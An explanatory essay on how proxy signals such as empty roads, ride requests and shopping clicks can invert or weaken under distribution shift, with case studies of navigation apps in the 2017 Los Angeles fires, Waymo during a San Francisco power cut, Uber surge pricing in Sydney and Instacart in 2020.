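# When a reliable signal reverses its meaning in emergencies and under distribution shift

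## How a reliable signal can come to mean the opposite

Route-planning software generally treats an empty road as a good one, because light traffic usually means a quick and fairly safe trip. During a wildfire, however, a road may be empty because the people who live along it have fled. The traffic measurement is still accurate, but a driver who relies on it may head towards the fire. The 2017 Los Angeles fires raised this worry about navigation apps.

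Light traffic is an example of a *proxy signal*, a quantity that a system measures in place of an outcome it cannot observe. The *outcome* is what the system's designers want it to predict or secure, such as a safe arrival or a patient's survival. A *regime* is a set of conditions under which the signal and the outcome have a stable relationship, so an ordinary day is one regime and an evacuation is another. An *inversion* is a change of regime after which a signal value that used to indicate a good outcome indicates a bad one. *Weakening* is a milder change, after which the signal predicts the outcome less well but does not reverse.

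A bad result alone does not establish an inversion. Suppose a storm raises the danger on empty roads from 0.1% to 2%, and on busy roads from 0.5% to 10%. Empty roads have become twenty times as dangerous, but busy roads are still five times as dangerous as empty ones. Showing an inversion requires outcomes for both values of the signal in both regimes, which are hard to get from records kept in an emergency.

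### Covariate shift and concept shift

Machine-learning researchers classify such events as *distribution shift*, meaning any difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is applied to. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses X for the input, Y for the outcome to be predicted, and E for the *environment*, a single source or period of data such as a hospital or a month. A shift has occurred when the joint distribution of X and Y is different in the new environment. The joint distribution combines how often each input occurs, P(X), with how the outcome depends on the input, P(Y|X).

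In *covariate shift*, only P(X) changes. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car detector trained only on pictures from sunny days. Rain and snow are new to it, but what counts as a car is the same in any weather. In *concept shift*, P(Y|X) changes. An inversion is an extreme concept shift in which P(Y|X) changes so much that the better value of the signal becomes the worse one.

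Real events often mix the two. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) describes joint shifts as more common than not in medicine. It also lists three possible causes of a change in P(Y|X): the causal mechanism may have changed, the mix of some hidden variable may have changed, or the way cases enter the data may distort the relation. All three look the same statistically but call for different remedies. The fire is an example of a change in a hidden variable.

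### The regime formula

Let X be the proxy signal, Y the outcome and R the regime. Then

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, R) × P(R | X), summed over all regimes R.

The overall danger on an empty road is the average of its danger in each regime, weighted by how often an empty road belongs to that regime. This is the law of total probability. The regime variable has precedents. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021), for example, uses a hidden context variable that determines the current data distribution, so every drift in the data comes from a drift in the context.

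The left side of the formula can change because the relation inside some regime changes or because the weights do. A fire changes the weights. For a driver in a fire, the weight on the fire regime rises from nearly zero to nearly one, while empty roads on ordinary days remain as safe as before. Barboza and colleagues call this change in weights confounder drift. A confounder is a variable that influences both the signal and the outcome. Their example is a treatment that doctors give more often to severely ill patients, who are also less likely to recover. If the mix of severity changes, the observed association between treatment and recovery can change too, even though the treatment works as before at each level of severity.

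So the same event can be a concept shift for a system that does not measure R and a covariate shift for one that takes R as an input. The relation between X and Y reverses for the first system, while P(Y|X, R) stays the same for the second, for which the fire is only an unusual combination of inputs. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) makes a similar point about tabular data, where changes in P(Y|X) are common because of missing variables and hidden confounders. In computer vision, covariate shift is more common.

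Adding a column to the table can correct an inversion only if the training data contain some fires. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the usual measure of concept shift has no definite value when some deployment inputs lie outside the range of the training data, because the training distribution's conditional probability is arbitrary for those inputs. A city with no fire on record has no estimate of how dangerous its empty roads are in a fire. Chen and Xia's own measure avoids this problem by pairing new inputs mostly with nearby old ones, but it still needs outcomes from the new conditions, which nobody has before the first fire.

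### A calculation with invented numbers

Every number in this example is invented. On ordinary days, 40% of a city's roads are empty, and each trip uses one road picked at random. The risk of a trip is 0.1% on an empty road and 0.5% on a busy one.

Now a fire breaks out, and 30% of the roads lie in an evacuated zone. We assume that every road in the zone is dangerous and no other road is. Of 1,000 roads, 300 are in the zone, of which 285 (95%) are empty and 15 are busy. Of the 700 roads elsewhere, 70 (10%) are empty and 630 are busy. The city therefore has 355 empty roads, of which 285 (80%) are dangerous, and 645 busy roads, of which 15 (2.3%) are dangerous. An empty road is now about 34.5 times as likely to be dangerous as a busy one, compared with a fifth as likely on an ordinary day.

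Next, pool the data. Suppose one trip in 1,000 happens during a fire, and take a million trips:

| Conditions | Road | Trips | Dangerous trips | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | Empty | 399,600 | 400 | 0.10% |
| Ordinary day | Busy | 599,400 | 2,997 | 0.50% |
| Fire | Empty | 355 | 285 | 80% |
| Fire | Busy | 645 | 15 | 2.3% |
| All trips | Empty | 399,955 | 685 | 0.17% |
| All trips | Busy | 600,045 | 3,012 | 0.50% |

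The formula gives the same result. Fires account for 355 of the 399,955 trips on empty roads, a weight of 0.089%, so the pooled danger on an empty road is 0.1% × 99.911% + 80.3% × 0.089% = 0.17%. On busy roads, fires account for 645 of the 600,045 trips, a weight of 0.107%, so the pooled danger is 0.5% × 99.893% + 2.3% × 0.107% = 0.50%.

Anyone with only the last two rows would conclude that empty roads are about a third as dangerous as busy ones. As an average that is correct. The fire has even left a visible mark on it, since 285 of the 685 dangerous trips on empty roads happened during fires, but the mark is too small to change the order. Nor would counting the total harm expose the problem. If drivers always took empty roads, about 1,800 trips in a million would be dangerous, against about 5,000 if they always took busy ones. A rule that sends people into the evacuated zone during a fire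 wins comfortably on the overall score. (A rule that switched to busy roads in a fire would bring the figure down to about 1,020.)

Standard training creates this weakness because it selects the model with the smallest average error on the training data. Liu and colleagues note that it tends to overemphasise majority groups. Ordinary days are a very large majority. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a model fitted to a single environment will use any associations that lower its error there. Some of these will be *spurious correlations*, which do not come from the feature causing the outcome and may not hold elsewhere. The usual example, which Liu and colleagues also use, is a classifier that recognises waterbirds by the water behind them and fails when one stands on land.

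The empty road only partly fits that picture. Light traffic probably does make an ordinary trip safer, since there are fewer cars to hit, so the association is not spurious on those days. In the fire, however, danger has started to cause the emptiness. If nobody had fled and 10% of the roads in the zone had been empty, as elsewhere, the danger would have been 30% on empty and busy roads alike. The signal would have become uninformative, but it would not have inverted. A signal can have a real causal link to the outcome and still invert, and Fokoué's division of features into causal and spurious has no obvious place for such a signal.

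### Simpson's paradox and Goodhart's law

Simpson's paradox is an association that appears, vanishes or reverses when groups are pooled. In Simpson's figures, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021), a treatment goes with a higher recovery rate among men (61% against 57%) and among women (44% against 40%). Overall, treated and untreated patients recover equally often, because most of the treated patients are women, who recover less often with or without treatment. The standard reversal requires that the association not run in opposite directions in any two groups and that group membership be correlated with treatment, but an inversion requires neither. In an inversion, the association runs in opposite directions in the two regimes, and the pooled figure follows the larger one. Empty roads are nearly as common in the invented fire (35.5%) as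 on ordinary days (40%), and the reversal could be just as sharp if the two shares were equal.

This kind of reversal overlaps with Simpson's paradox if that name is used more broadly. In *De-paradox Tree*, Teng and Lin (2026) count two structures as sources of the paradox: the confounding in Simpson's table, and a population whose subgroups have different effects, some in line with the overall association and some opposed to it. The empty road has the second structure, with the regimes as subgroups.

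Goodhart's law concerns measures that fail because somebody optimises them. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. In a fire, an empty road can signal danger without any such pressure, because the residents would flee and leave it empty even if navigation software did not exist.

"Extremal" Goodhart, one of the variants that Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, combines the two ideas. Selecting for high values of a proxy pushes a system into a region where the old relation no longer holds, sometimes because the system follows different rules there. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers this variant harder to anticipate than plain noise in the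 proxy, because behaviour changes sharply at the boundary. Choosing a route is also selection. In the invented example, the fire reverses the signal, and acting on it raises a driver's chance of danger from 30% on a road picked at random to 80% on an empty one.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising a measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. In their analysis, which form applies depends on how often very large gaps between the goal and the measure occur. The distinction closely resembles the one between a signal weakening and a signal inverting, but it does not require a change of regime.

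### Three questions for every case

The first question is whether anyone could have anticipated the reversal. Almost anything looks foreseeable in hindsight, so a "yes" must rest on something people knew beforehand. In the case of the empty road, everyone already knew that evacuations empty roads. A designer could have anticipated the reversal by asking what besides good conditions produces the same reading. This requires no data, so it is possible even when the records contain no emergency.

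Another question is whether the system or its operators could have seen the reversal as it happened. A *runtime monitor* is a check that runs while a system is in use and warns when its inputs, outputs or results look unusual. A *fallback* is what the system does once it stops relying on its usual signal, such as dropping the signal or asking a person. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can fail silently when conditions shift, and that monitors that only compare new inputs with old ones also react to harmless changes. In the invented city, the share of empty roads falls from 40% to 35.5% during the fire, a drop that a busy Friday might also cause. Had the share stayed at 40%, a monitor tracking it would have had nothing to detect, however dangerous the empty roads became. A map of where the empty roads are, or a call from the fire service, would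 give a better warning.

Even weak evidence of a fire would be enough to reverse the signal. If the router estimates the chance of a fire at only 1%, the danger is 0.9% on an empty road and 0.52% on a busy one.

The remaining question is whether a test could have found the reversal before deployment. A random sample of 10,000 past trips would contain about ten from fires, three or four of them on empty roads, and these would barely affect an average score. Scoring the fire trips separately would expose the problem if somebody had collected and labeled enough of them. Where no such records exist, researchers can build test data that deliberately reverses the correlation. Somebody has to suspect the signal before building such a test, so if the answer to the first question is no, the answer here will usually be no too, unless the testers routinely reverse every important signal.

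## Navigation apps and empty roads in the 2017 Los Angeles fires

In the first week of December 2017, strong winds drove several wildfires across Southern California. The Los Angeles Fire Department (LAFD, 2017) reported that the Creek Fire, on the northern edge of the city, burned 15,619 acres. The Skirball Fire was much smaller, but it started beside Interstate 405, the main freeway between the San Fernando Valley and the jobs on the west side of the city. Firefighters responded at 4:52 a.m. on Wednesday 6 December, and the fire eventually covered 422 acres, according to LAFD's *Skirball Fire Update* (2017).

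Wildfire Today (2017) reported that morning that the fire had closed every lane of the freeway. By 9 a.m. the southbound lanes were open again, but the northbound lanes were still blocked, according to 23ABC (2017). The whole freeway had reopened by 4:40 p.m. In the meantime, Carrier Management reported, thousands of drivers looked for another way through the hills. Officials were evacuating those same hills. Their mandatory order, which YubaNet (2017) published, covered the area east of the freeway from Mulholland Drive down to Sunset Boulevard, and residents of about 700 homes had to leave.

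Around the middle of Wednesday morning, a USA Today reporter trying to reach the Getty Center, a museum beside the freeway, asked Waze for an alternative route. Waze, a Google-owned navigation app that relies heavily on information from its users, suggested back streets through Bel Air, with a turn onto Bellagio Road. A police officer at the turn was stopping drivers because the road led into the fire. The app showed neither the roadblock nor the fire, according to the reporter's article, which the television station KARE 11 (2017) carried.

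Other drivers complained on Twitter. One wrote that Waze was directing people into the burning neighbourhoods, and another that it had suggested a route through a wildfire to save him eight minutes. Several complaints were about the 405 itself, which the apps still treated as open.

The Los Angeles Police Department issued its warning the same day. The Los Angeles Times reported, and NZ Herald (2017) repeated, that police had asked drivers to avoid navigation apps because the apps were sending people onto more open routes, which were streets in burning neighbourhoods. Department spokesman Mike Lopez gave a milder version, telling Carrier Management that Wednesday's message had been to use the apps cautiously near the fires and to obey roadblocks. CNET's *California wildfires* (2017) reports that the department first said on Thursday that it was still investigating how to advise motorists,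 and that Lopez then repeated the advice to be cautious.

On Friday, city councilman Paul Koretz introduced a motion about the apps, which he said had recommended streets inside evacuation areas "because the data indicated there was no traffic" (Koretz, 2017). He asked the council to have the fire and transportation departments report on their efforts to work with app developers to prevent this.

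### How an evacuated street comes to look fast

Each navigation company keeps its own routing algorithm secret, but the general method is standard. The software stores the map as a network of short road segments. Phones running the app send in their positions every few seconds, and the software matches each phone to a segment and works out how fast it is moving. It then combines these live speeds with the usual speed for that hour and day of the week:

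estimated speed = w × live speed + (1 − w) × usual speed

The weight w is close to one when many phones are on the segment and falls to zero when there are none. Dividing the segment's length by the estimated speed gives a travel time. The router adds up the times along each possible route, adds any penalties (such as for awkward turns or small residential streets), and offers the route with the lowest total. A report from a driver or a city can add a delay to a segment or remove it from the map.

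*LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017), from the public radio station KPCC, lists similar factors: speed, distance, traffic and a preference for main roads over small ones. Waze was known for giving a lot of weight to short trips and little to main roads.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a freeway closes and the main road beside it fills up. The main road is 6 km long and traffic on it moves at 10 km/h, so the drive takes 36 minutes. Traffic on an 8 km canyon road normally moves at 40 km/h, so that drive takes 12 minutes. On an ordinary day, drivers would soon discover the canyon road and slow it down, perhaps to 16 km/h. The drive would then take 30 minutes and offer little advantage. But if the police have evacuated the canyon and blocked its entrance, no phones are moving on the road, so w is zero and the estimate stays at 12 minutes for as long as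 the road is shut.

"The data indicated there was no traffic" may overstate what the data showed. A router can also favor a road because it has no data about it and assumes the speed of a normal day. A closed freeway stops producing data once the last cars have left, which may be why some apps kept recommending the 405. Missing reports after an earthquake create a similar problem.

The speed estimate may have been correct, since a car might well have crossed the evacuated part of Bel Air at 40 km/h if no officer had stopped it. But the router did not measure whether the road was open.

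### Why the closures came late

Before the fires, Waze had an agreement to receive street closures and detours from the city and county in exchange for aggregated data about its users' driving, according to LAist's *LA city and county swap traffic info for Waze drivers' data*. This channel was slow during the fires. Transportation officials told KPCC that a closure starts with officers in the field and goes through several checks before it reaches Waze. The city had no such agreement with Google Maps, which took some of its alerts from Waze. KPCC noted that nobody had sent the apps the borders of the evacuation zone.

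Users could also report hazards, but a report did not always change the route. One driver complained that Waze would not let him mark the 405 as closed because he was not near it. That rule presumably prevents false reports, but it works badly for an evacuated street, where few users are left to report anything.

Waze's spokeswoman Chelsea Russo told USA Today that the app would normally have shown such neighbourhoods as off limits within an hour or two, but nobody published a measurement of the delay on 6 December. The fire was already about five hours old when the reporter met the roadblock, though the article does not give the time police closed that road. Russo told Carrier Management that the fires were moving so fast that Waze had trouble keeping up.

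The number of closures gives some idea of the workload. On Thursday Waze counted 110 closed road segments, of which the city's transportation department had identified only 13, according to Jalopnik's *LA Police Ask Drivers To Avoid Using Navigation Apps*. Waze's volunteer map editors probably supplied many of the rest. Russo told Carrier Management the same day that there were about 150 closures. By Friday afternoon the total was 443, the company told Inverse (*California Fires*, 2017). Waze said the process had "worked as efficiently as it could". That may be true, but the reporter's trip was on Wednesday morning, before the hard work on the maps, which Russo dated to that afternoon.

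### What the evidence supports

Good evidence shows that apps sent some drivers towards the evacuated area. The reporter's trip is the best evidence, because the article gives the destination, the road and the roadblock. Slate's *Can You Trust Waze During an Emergency Like the California Wildfires?* (2017) reports that officials at closed roads also had to turn back cars that apps had directed there. Officials in KPCC's coverage described drivers whom the apps had routed into burning neighbourhoods.

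There is much less evidence that anyone reached the flames this way. Rosario Herrera, a police spokeswoman, told Jalopnik that the department knew of no specific case in which an app had led a driver to a fire, and that the warning was preventive. This is consistent with cars being turned back at roadblocks before they reached the fire. Slate also noted that the police were not alleging a systematic fault in the apps. I put little weight on that as a defence of the apps, because a police department in the middle of a fire cannot audit routing software.

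No report attributed an injury to the apps' routing. The fire department's final figures for the Skirball Fire were three minor injuries, all to firefighters, and no deaths. Koretz was describing a risk when he told City News Service, in remarks MyNewsLA published, that the apps had steered drivers into "life-threatening danger". The evidence for how many drivers the apps misdirected, and for how far Google Maps and Apple Maps shared the problem, comes mostly from drivers' posts.

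It is unclear whether the empty roads caused the bad directions, since a road closure missing from the apps' data would have been enough to cause them. Residents near the Sepulveda Pass had complained for years that Waze sent heavy traffic through their canyon roads on normal days, so the app might have chosen Bel Air that morning even if its streets had carried their usual traffic. Showing that the evacuation made the directions worse would require comparing how often the apps recommended those streets before and after residents left. Only the companies had the logs, and they did not publish such a comparison.

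Koretz said that the apps sent drivers down the streets because they were empty, and that these drivers then caused congestion that got in the way of residents and fire engines. Both can be true at different times or on different streets. But congestion would also have slowed the phones on those streets, which would have raised the estimated travel time and made the router less likely to send drivers there. The misrouting lasts longest on a street that stays empty because a roadblock stops each arriving car at the entrance.

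I think the 2017 fires are a convincing example of how a signal can reverse its meaning. In the evacuated area, an empty street was very likely closed or dangerous, while the crowded roads outside it were at least passable. But the fires give only a weak measurement of the reversal, because nobody has data comparing outcomes on busy and empty roads.

### Possible remedies and their costs

Koretz told City News Service that "a simple change in the program code" could prevent a repeat. Removing a road from a navigation app's network is simple, but it is hard to identify the right roads early enough and to remove them without trapping the people who still need them.

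Official closure feeds are the most direct source, because they come from the agency that closes the road. But they take staff time when staff are busiest. Checking each closure slows the feed, but an unchecked error could send evacuees away from their only way out. Sending whole evacuation zones would be quicker than sending hundreds of individual road segments. Genasys (2023), a company that sells software for drawing such zones, advertises a link to Waze, but its sales brochure gives no figures on how quickly the zones reach drivers.

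A router could also treat the edge of the fire as a hard limit. Satellites can supply the outline without any work by the city, but it is coarse. The maps have a resolution of about 4 to 6 km and refresh at most about once an hour, according to Google's *SOS Alerts, wildfire estimated impacted areas*, and Google warns that the boundary is not an evacuation zone. The Skirball Fire covered about 1.7 square kilometres, while a single square 4 km across covers 16. A limit drawn that roughly would either miss such a fire or close a large part of the city around it. The limit would also have to block routes into the area but allow routes out, since a ban on every road inside the line would leave residents without directions to escape.

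The remaining idea is to treat a sudden loss of traffic on a normally busy road as a warning. This needs no outside data, because the software can compare the current number of phones on the road with the usual number. If a road usually has 60 phones an hour and now has none, chance can't plausibly explain the drop. On a quiet canyon road that usually has three, an hour with none will occur about 5% of the time, assuming the cars arrive independently. A city with 10,000 such roads would produce about 500 false alarms every hour. The method therefore works best on main roads, or on whole neighbourhoods if the software combines the counts from their small streets.

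It would also have to distinguish an evacuation from a holiday. One way is to divide the road's traffic, as a share of its normal level, by the same share for the whole city. If a holiday cuts traffic to 40% of normal everywhere, the ratio is 1. If an evacuated road falls to 3% while the rest of the city stays at 100%, the ratio is 0.03. Holidays don't affect every area equally, and an office district may empty while the beach fills up, but their dates are known and last year's data can be used to predict the pattern. An evacuated area has a sharp boundary, and many cars leave it within an hour or two, few of which return. The roads just outside the boundary are often jammed. A phone network failure can also make traffic seem to vanish, but then the phones disappear from the data without first leaving the area.

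Even without certainty, the router could stop offering the road as a shortcut until a person or an official feed confirms that it is open, while still giving directions to anyone leaving. If the road were empty only because of a holiday, the mistake would delay some drivers by a few minutes. The more serious weakness is that the alarm sounds only after most residents have gone, because their street is full while they are leaving.

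### The apps since 2017 and the fires of January 2025

Koretz's motion was still pending in committee in July 2018, and the Bel Air-Beverly Crest Neighborhood Council (2018) asked the city to take it up again. The problem apparently came back in the Getty and Palisades fires of 2019, according to *Los Angeles City Hall wants mobile apps to help ease traffic* (Garcia, 2019), but the report's only detail is a quotation from Koretz about Bel Air that could equally describe 2017.

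The apps themselves have changed more. According to Google's help pages, Google Maps now alerts drivers when they select a route that enters an area affected by a wildfire, flood, earthquake or tropical storm. *Wildfire boundary maps expand to new countries in Europe and Africa* (Royz and Tendler, 2024) describes the July 2024 expansion of Google's wildfire maps to 15 more countries and how fire information appears over driving directions. These features warn the driver, but Google does not describe them as a rule that keeps the route out of the fire. A warning is probably more sensible than such a rule because Google's fire outlines may be wrong by several miles.

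In July 2026 the mapping company Esri began letting public agencies pass live road closures from its software to both Google Maps and Waze, which removes a step between the agency's map and the driver's phone. More than 100 communities were contributing, according to Mitchell in *Esri Opens Community Maps Road Closure Sharing to Google Maps And Waze*. However, an officer at a roadblock still has to tell the agency about the closure.

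The fires of January 2025, which killed 31 people and destroyed more than 15,000 buildings, were a far more severe test. The best traffic data from them show congested roads, not empty ones. Researchers at the University of Maryland used location data from vehicles to reconstruct the evacuation of Pacific Palisades. Two hours after the first report of smoke, traffic through Temescal Canyon had slowed to 9 mph, and it later fell to 6 mph. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Research Sheds Light on Palisades Fire Pileups*, traffic stopped completely at 3:15 p.m. on Sunset Boulevard near Palisades Drive, where people abandoned their cars and fled on foot. One evacuee, whose trip took eight hours, told KQED (2025) that police sent her west and first responders then turned her back east.

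On Sunset Boulevard that afternoon, heavy traffic was a bad sign, as it is on an ordinary day. While residents are leaving a fire, the dangerous roads are crowded. The signal reverses only afterwards, when the streets they have left are empty but dangerous. A router that preferred busy roads whenever it detected a fire would have sent people into the worst of the Palisades gridlock.

Google (2025) said during the fires that both of its apps were showing road closures and shelters. The Maryland researchers and the California Transportation Commission (2025) focus their accounts of the evacuation on congestion, road closures and poor visibility, and do not report apps sending drivers towards the flames. This is only weak evidence that the problem did not recur, because a study of speeds on major roads would not detect a few dozen cars turning round at a roadblock.

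### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

Several of these remedies rely on a person to check something, and an emergency can send that person hundreds of cases at once. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had this problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and put out traffic lights. Fortune (2025) reported that some of its cars stopped at junctions or in the middle of them. Waymo suspended its service.

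Waymo's cars are designed to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but a car may ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The outage caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the backlog left some cars waiting in the road. The company said the same method had worked in smaller outages.

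A short calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 30 remote workers are on duty and each request takes two minutes, so they can answer 15 a minute. At one request a minute, hardly anyone waits. At 20 a minute, the queue grows by five every minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes 20 minutes to reach the front. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in total, according to The Voice of San Francisco, but the company declined to tell city supervisors how many it has for each car on the road.

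*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it probably counted each stop as a separate car. It also reports that people had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times, and that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

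The fallback failed here, but the signal did not reverse its meaning. A dark traffic light meant the same thing during the outage as before it, and treating the intersection as a four-way stop was still the right response. The difference was the number of cars requesting help at the same moment. Waiting for an answer is a reasonable precaution for one car with a short queue for help ahead of it, but when hundreds of cars waited, they blocked the streets.

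The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that he and Matt Wansley had already called for emergency planning that covered overwhelmed remote assistants. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he also suggested that poor handling of the queue could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone, for example when one stuck robotaxi blocks another and the system treats them as separate cases.

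Waymo has since changed the procedure. Its product director, Chinmay Jain, told the supervisors that the company can now alert the whole fleet to a regional outage, so that cars at dark traffic lights do not need to request remote assistance. This shortens the queue of requests but removes the human check during the most unusual conditions, which is reasonable only if the cars handle dark junctions well without it. Smith noted that if the power cut had taken down all wireless communications, the cars could not have received any remote assistance. An alert to the fleet would have failed for the same reason.

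## Recommendations and surge prices when demand comes from a crisis

Waymo's taxis got stuck in San Francisco because too many requests for help arrived at once. Ride-hailing apps, online shops and news feeds take a rush of requests or clicks as a sign of what people want and automatically adjust prices or rankings. During a crisis, people may click, buy and request rides for reasons these systems don't record.

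### What a click or a request stands for

Recommender systems choose which products, articles or posts to show each user. They cannot measure how much someone will value an item, so they mostly learn from past behaviour. In a common method called matrix factorisation, the system represents each user and each item as a short list of numbers. To score an item for a user, it multiplies their two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Training adjusts the lists until the items a person clicked or bought score higher than the ones they ignored. The system then recommends other items with high scores. A popularity ranking counts everyone's recent clicks or purchases and puts the largest totals first.

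Both methods rely on people choosing what they value. *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre, 2025) explicitly treats every recorded interaction as a positive preference, which is safe for its data, five-star book reviews. Clicks are weaker evidence of preference, but they are still informative. In *The Ranking Effect* (2025), an experiment in which 585 people chose posts from a Reddit page, interest in a post's topic raised the odds of choosing it by about 40%, which would turn a 10% chance into 13.5%.

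Popularity is harder to interpret because the recommender helps create it. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), simulated purchases became more concentrated as shoppers followed recommendations over 24 rounds.

These systems also depend on the link between behaviour and value staying the same. *Using Interventions to Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Text-Matching Recommendation Systems* (2022) allows for outside events that make some searches much more common, but assumes for simplicity that the same results remain relevant, which in effect treats a crisis as a covariate shift.

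Surge pricing raises fares in an area when requests outnumber the available cars. Uber's reasons are that the higher fare brings in more drivers and that people who do not want to pay it can wait or travel some other way. The software therefore treats a rise in requests as a sign that a higher fare will produce more rides. This works only if drivers are free to come and riders can safely wait.

### Uber's fares during the Sydney siege

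On 15 December 2014, a gunman took 17 people hostage in a café in Martin Place, in Sydney's central business district. Police advised people to leave the area, but restrictions on trains and buses made that harder, according to SiliconANGLE's *Uber unfairly attacked over surge pricing during Sydney terror attack* (2014). Many of them opened Uber, and the software raised fares, as it would have done after a concert, because there were more requests than cars.

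Fares reached four times the normal rate, with a minimum of A$100. Riders saw the explanation "Demand is off the charts!" in the app, The Tribune reported. Uber's Sydney office then defended the increase on Twitter, expressing concern about events in the district and explaining that fares had risen "to encourage more drivers to come online" (Netimperative, 2014). Within an hour of that message, the company reversed its position, according to The Conversation. It made rides out of the district free and offered refunds, which CNNMoney (2014) put at up to A$200.

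Uber's accounts of its reaction are not entirely consistent. It first told the New York Times that it had capped the surge "as soon as we became aware of the situation" (quoted in The Next Web, 2014). But the tweet defending the fares mentioned the events, so somebody at Uber knew about them while the higher fares still applied. Eight days after the siege began, the company published a more candid account, *An Apology* (Curran, 2014), which called the failure to stop surge pricing immediately "the wrong decision" and said that Uber had fully refunded all the higher fares. Mumbrella's *Uber apologises over Sydney Siege price surge* noted that the apology did not address the tweets.

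Uber could have anticipated the problem, because its prices had already doubled during Hurricane Sandy in 2012. In July 2014, five months before the siege, Uber agreed with New York's attorney general to cap fares during "abnormal disruptions of the market". The cap limited fares to the range of the previous 60 days, excluding the three highest prices, according to the Associated Press's *NY reaches price limit deal with car service Uber* (2014). VentureBeat reported that the policy would cover other American cities too, but Uber did not apply it in Sydney.

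If the four highest multiples of the normal fare in those 60 days were 9, 5, 4 and 2.8, the cap would be 2.8. The first three numbers are invented, but 2.8 is the cap Uber used in New York's blizzard of January 2015, according to Mediaite's *NYC Brokers Deal with Uber to Cap Surge Pricing, Warns Other Companies*. The formula keeps the fare within a range that riders and drivers have recently experienced. It does not help the software recognise an emergency, so a person still has to declare one.

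After Sydney, Uber promised a global policy, but in later emergencies fares still surged before the company stopped them. Fortune (2017) reported that Uber suspended surge pricing nearly an hour after the London Bridge attack began in June 2017 and later refunded fares. *Uber and Lyft halt surge pricing after New York City shooting* (Davalos, 2022) describes how Uber's and Lyft's fares rose after a 2022 shooting on the Brooklyn subway before the companies turned off surge pricing in the surrounding area.

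Sydney had another price surge in March 2023, when the rail network broke down. Some passengers reported paying up to A$500 for trips that usually cost about A$40 (The New Daily, 2023). The state government then made Uber part of its incident response. Under the agreement, described in the NSW Government's *The Minns Labor Government and Uber reach Australian first agreement*, Uber limits surge pricing until other transport is available and demand has fallen. The state's transport centre also sends Uber real-time updates, which give it information that ride requests alone do not contain. The agreement still permits some surge pricing as an incentive for drivers.

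### Does the economic defence of surge pricing hold in an emergency?

The defence of surge pricing deserves to be taken seriously, because a normal fare doesn't help someone who can't find a car. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 people suddenly want to leave a district with 100 available cars, each of which can make one trip in the next hour. Assume that quadrupling the fare doubles the number of cars and halves the number of people asking for one. At the higher fare, 200 cars take 200 people out of the district, compared with 100 people at the normal fare.

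Now suppose the police are stopping drivers from entering. The number of cars stays at 100 whatever the fare. To bring requests down from 400 to 100, the fare would have to quadruple twice, to 16 times normal, and it would not move any more people. It would only decide who gets the 100 rides, favouring people with more money over people in more danger. If everyone has to leave and nobody can wait, even that fare will not bring requests down to 100. The defence fails in this case because it relied on higher fares increasing the number of rides.

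Sydney was probably somewhere in between. Reports from the time describe police telling people to leave but mention no order keeping drivers out of the whole district. Drivers may well have been able to reach its edges, so higher pay could have attracted some of them. Uber's apology gives no figure for how many came.

Uber's eventual solution was better than either a high fare or a simple cap. It paid for the free rides itself, which let it keep an incentive for drivers. When rides are free, people who could have walked may take cars from people who couldn't. But in a short emergency that seems preferable to rationing by price, and a company can reduce the problem by limiting the offer to trips out of the affected area.

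The rise in requests in Sydney kept its usual meaning, since people did want more cars than were available. But the meaning of a high fare may have reversed for drivers. It normally marks a good place to look for work, and during the siege it marked the streets near a gunman. The reports do not cover what happened to the drivers who followed the fares or to those who stayed away.

### Shopping data in the spring of 2020

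The pandemic disrupted many more systems, and for longer. Heaven reported in *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models* that toilet paper, face masks and hand sanitiser were among the top searches on Amazon in mid-April 2020, having replaced phone cases, chargers and Lego within a few days. Retailers' software had been trained on the behaviour of shoppers who bought toilet paper occasionally and yoga trousers for exercise. Hospital alert systems had trouble with a sudden change in their patients in the same months.

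Instacart is an American grocery delivery company whose workers, called shoppers, collect orders placed through its app from ordinary supermarkets. The company often does not know what is on the shelves, so a model estimates the chance that a shopper will find each item. Shoppers mark items as found or not found, and the model is trained on these records. According to Instacart figures reported in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020), the measure the company used to judge these predictions fell from 93% to 61% from mid-March, then recovered to about 85% by June.

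The company responded by limiting the model to more recent data. In Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic* (2020), its chief technology officer said the model had used the past 30 days of data and now used only a week or even three days. Vanian reports a new limit of ten days. According to both, the model now ran every hour.

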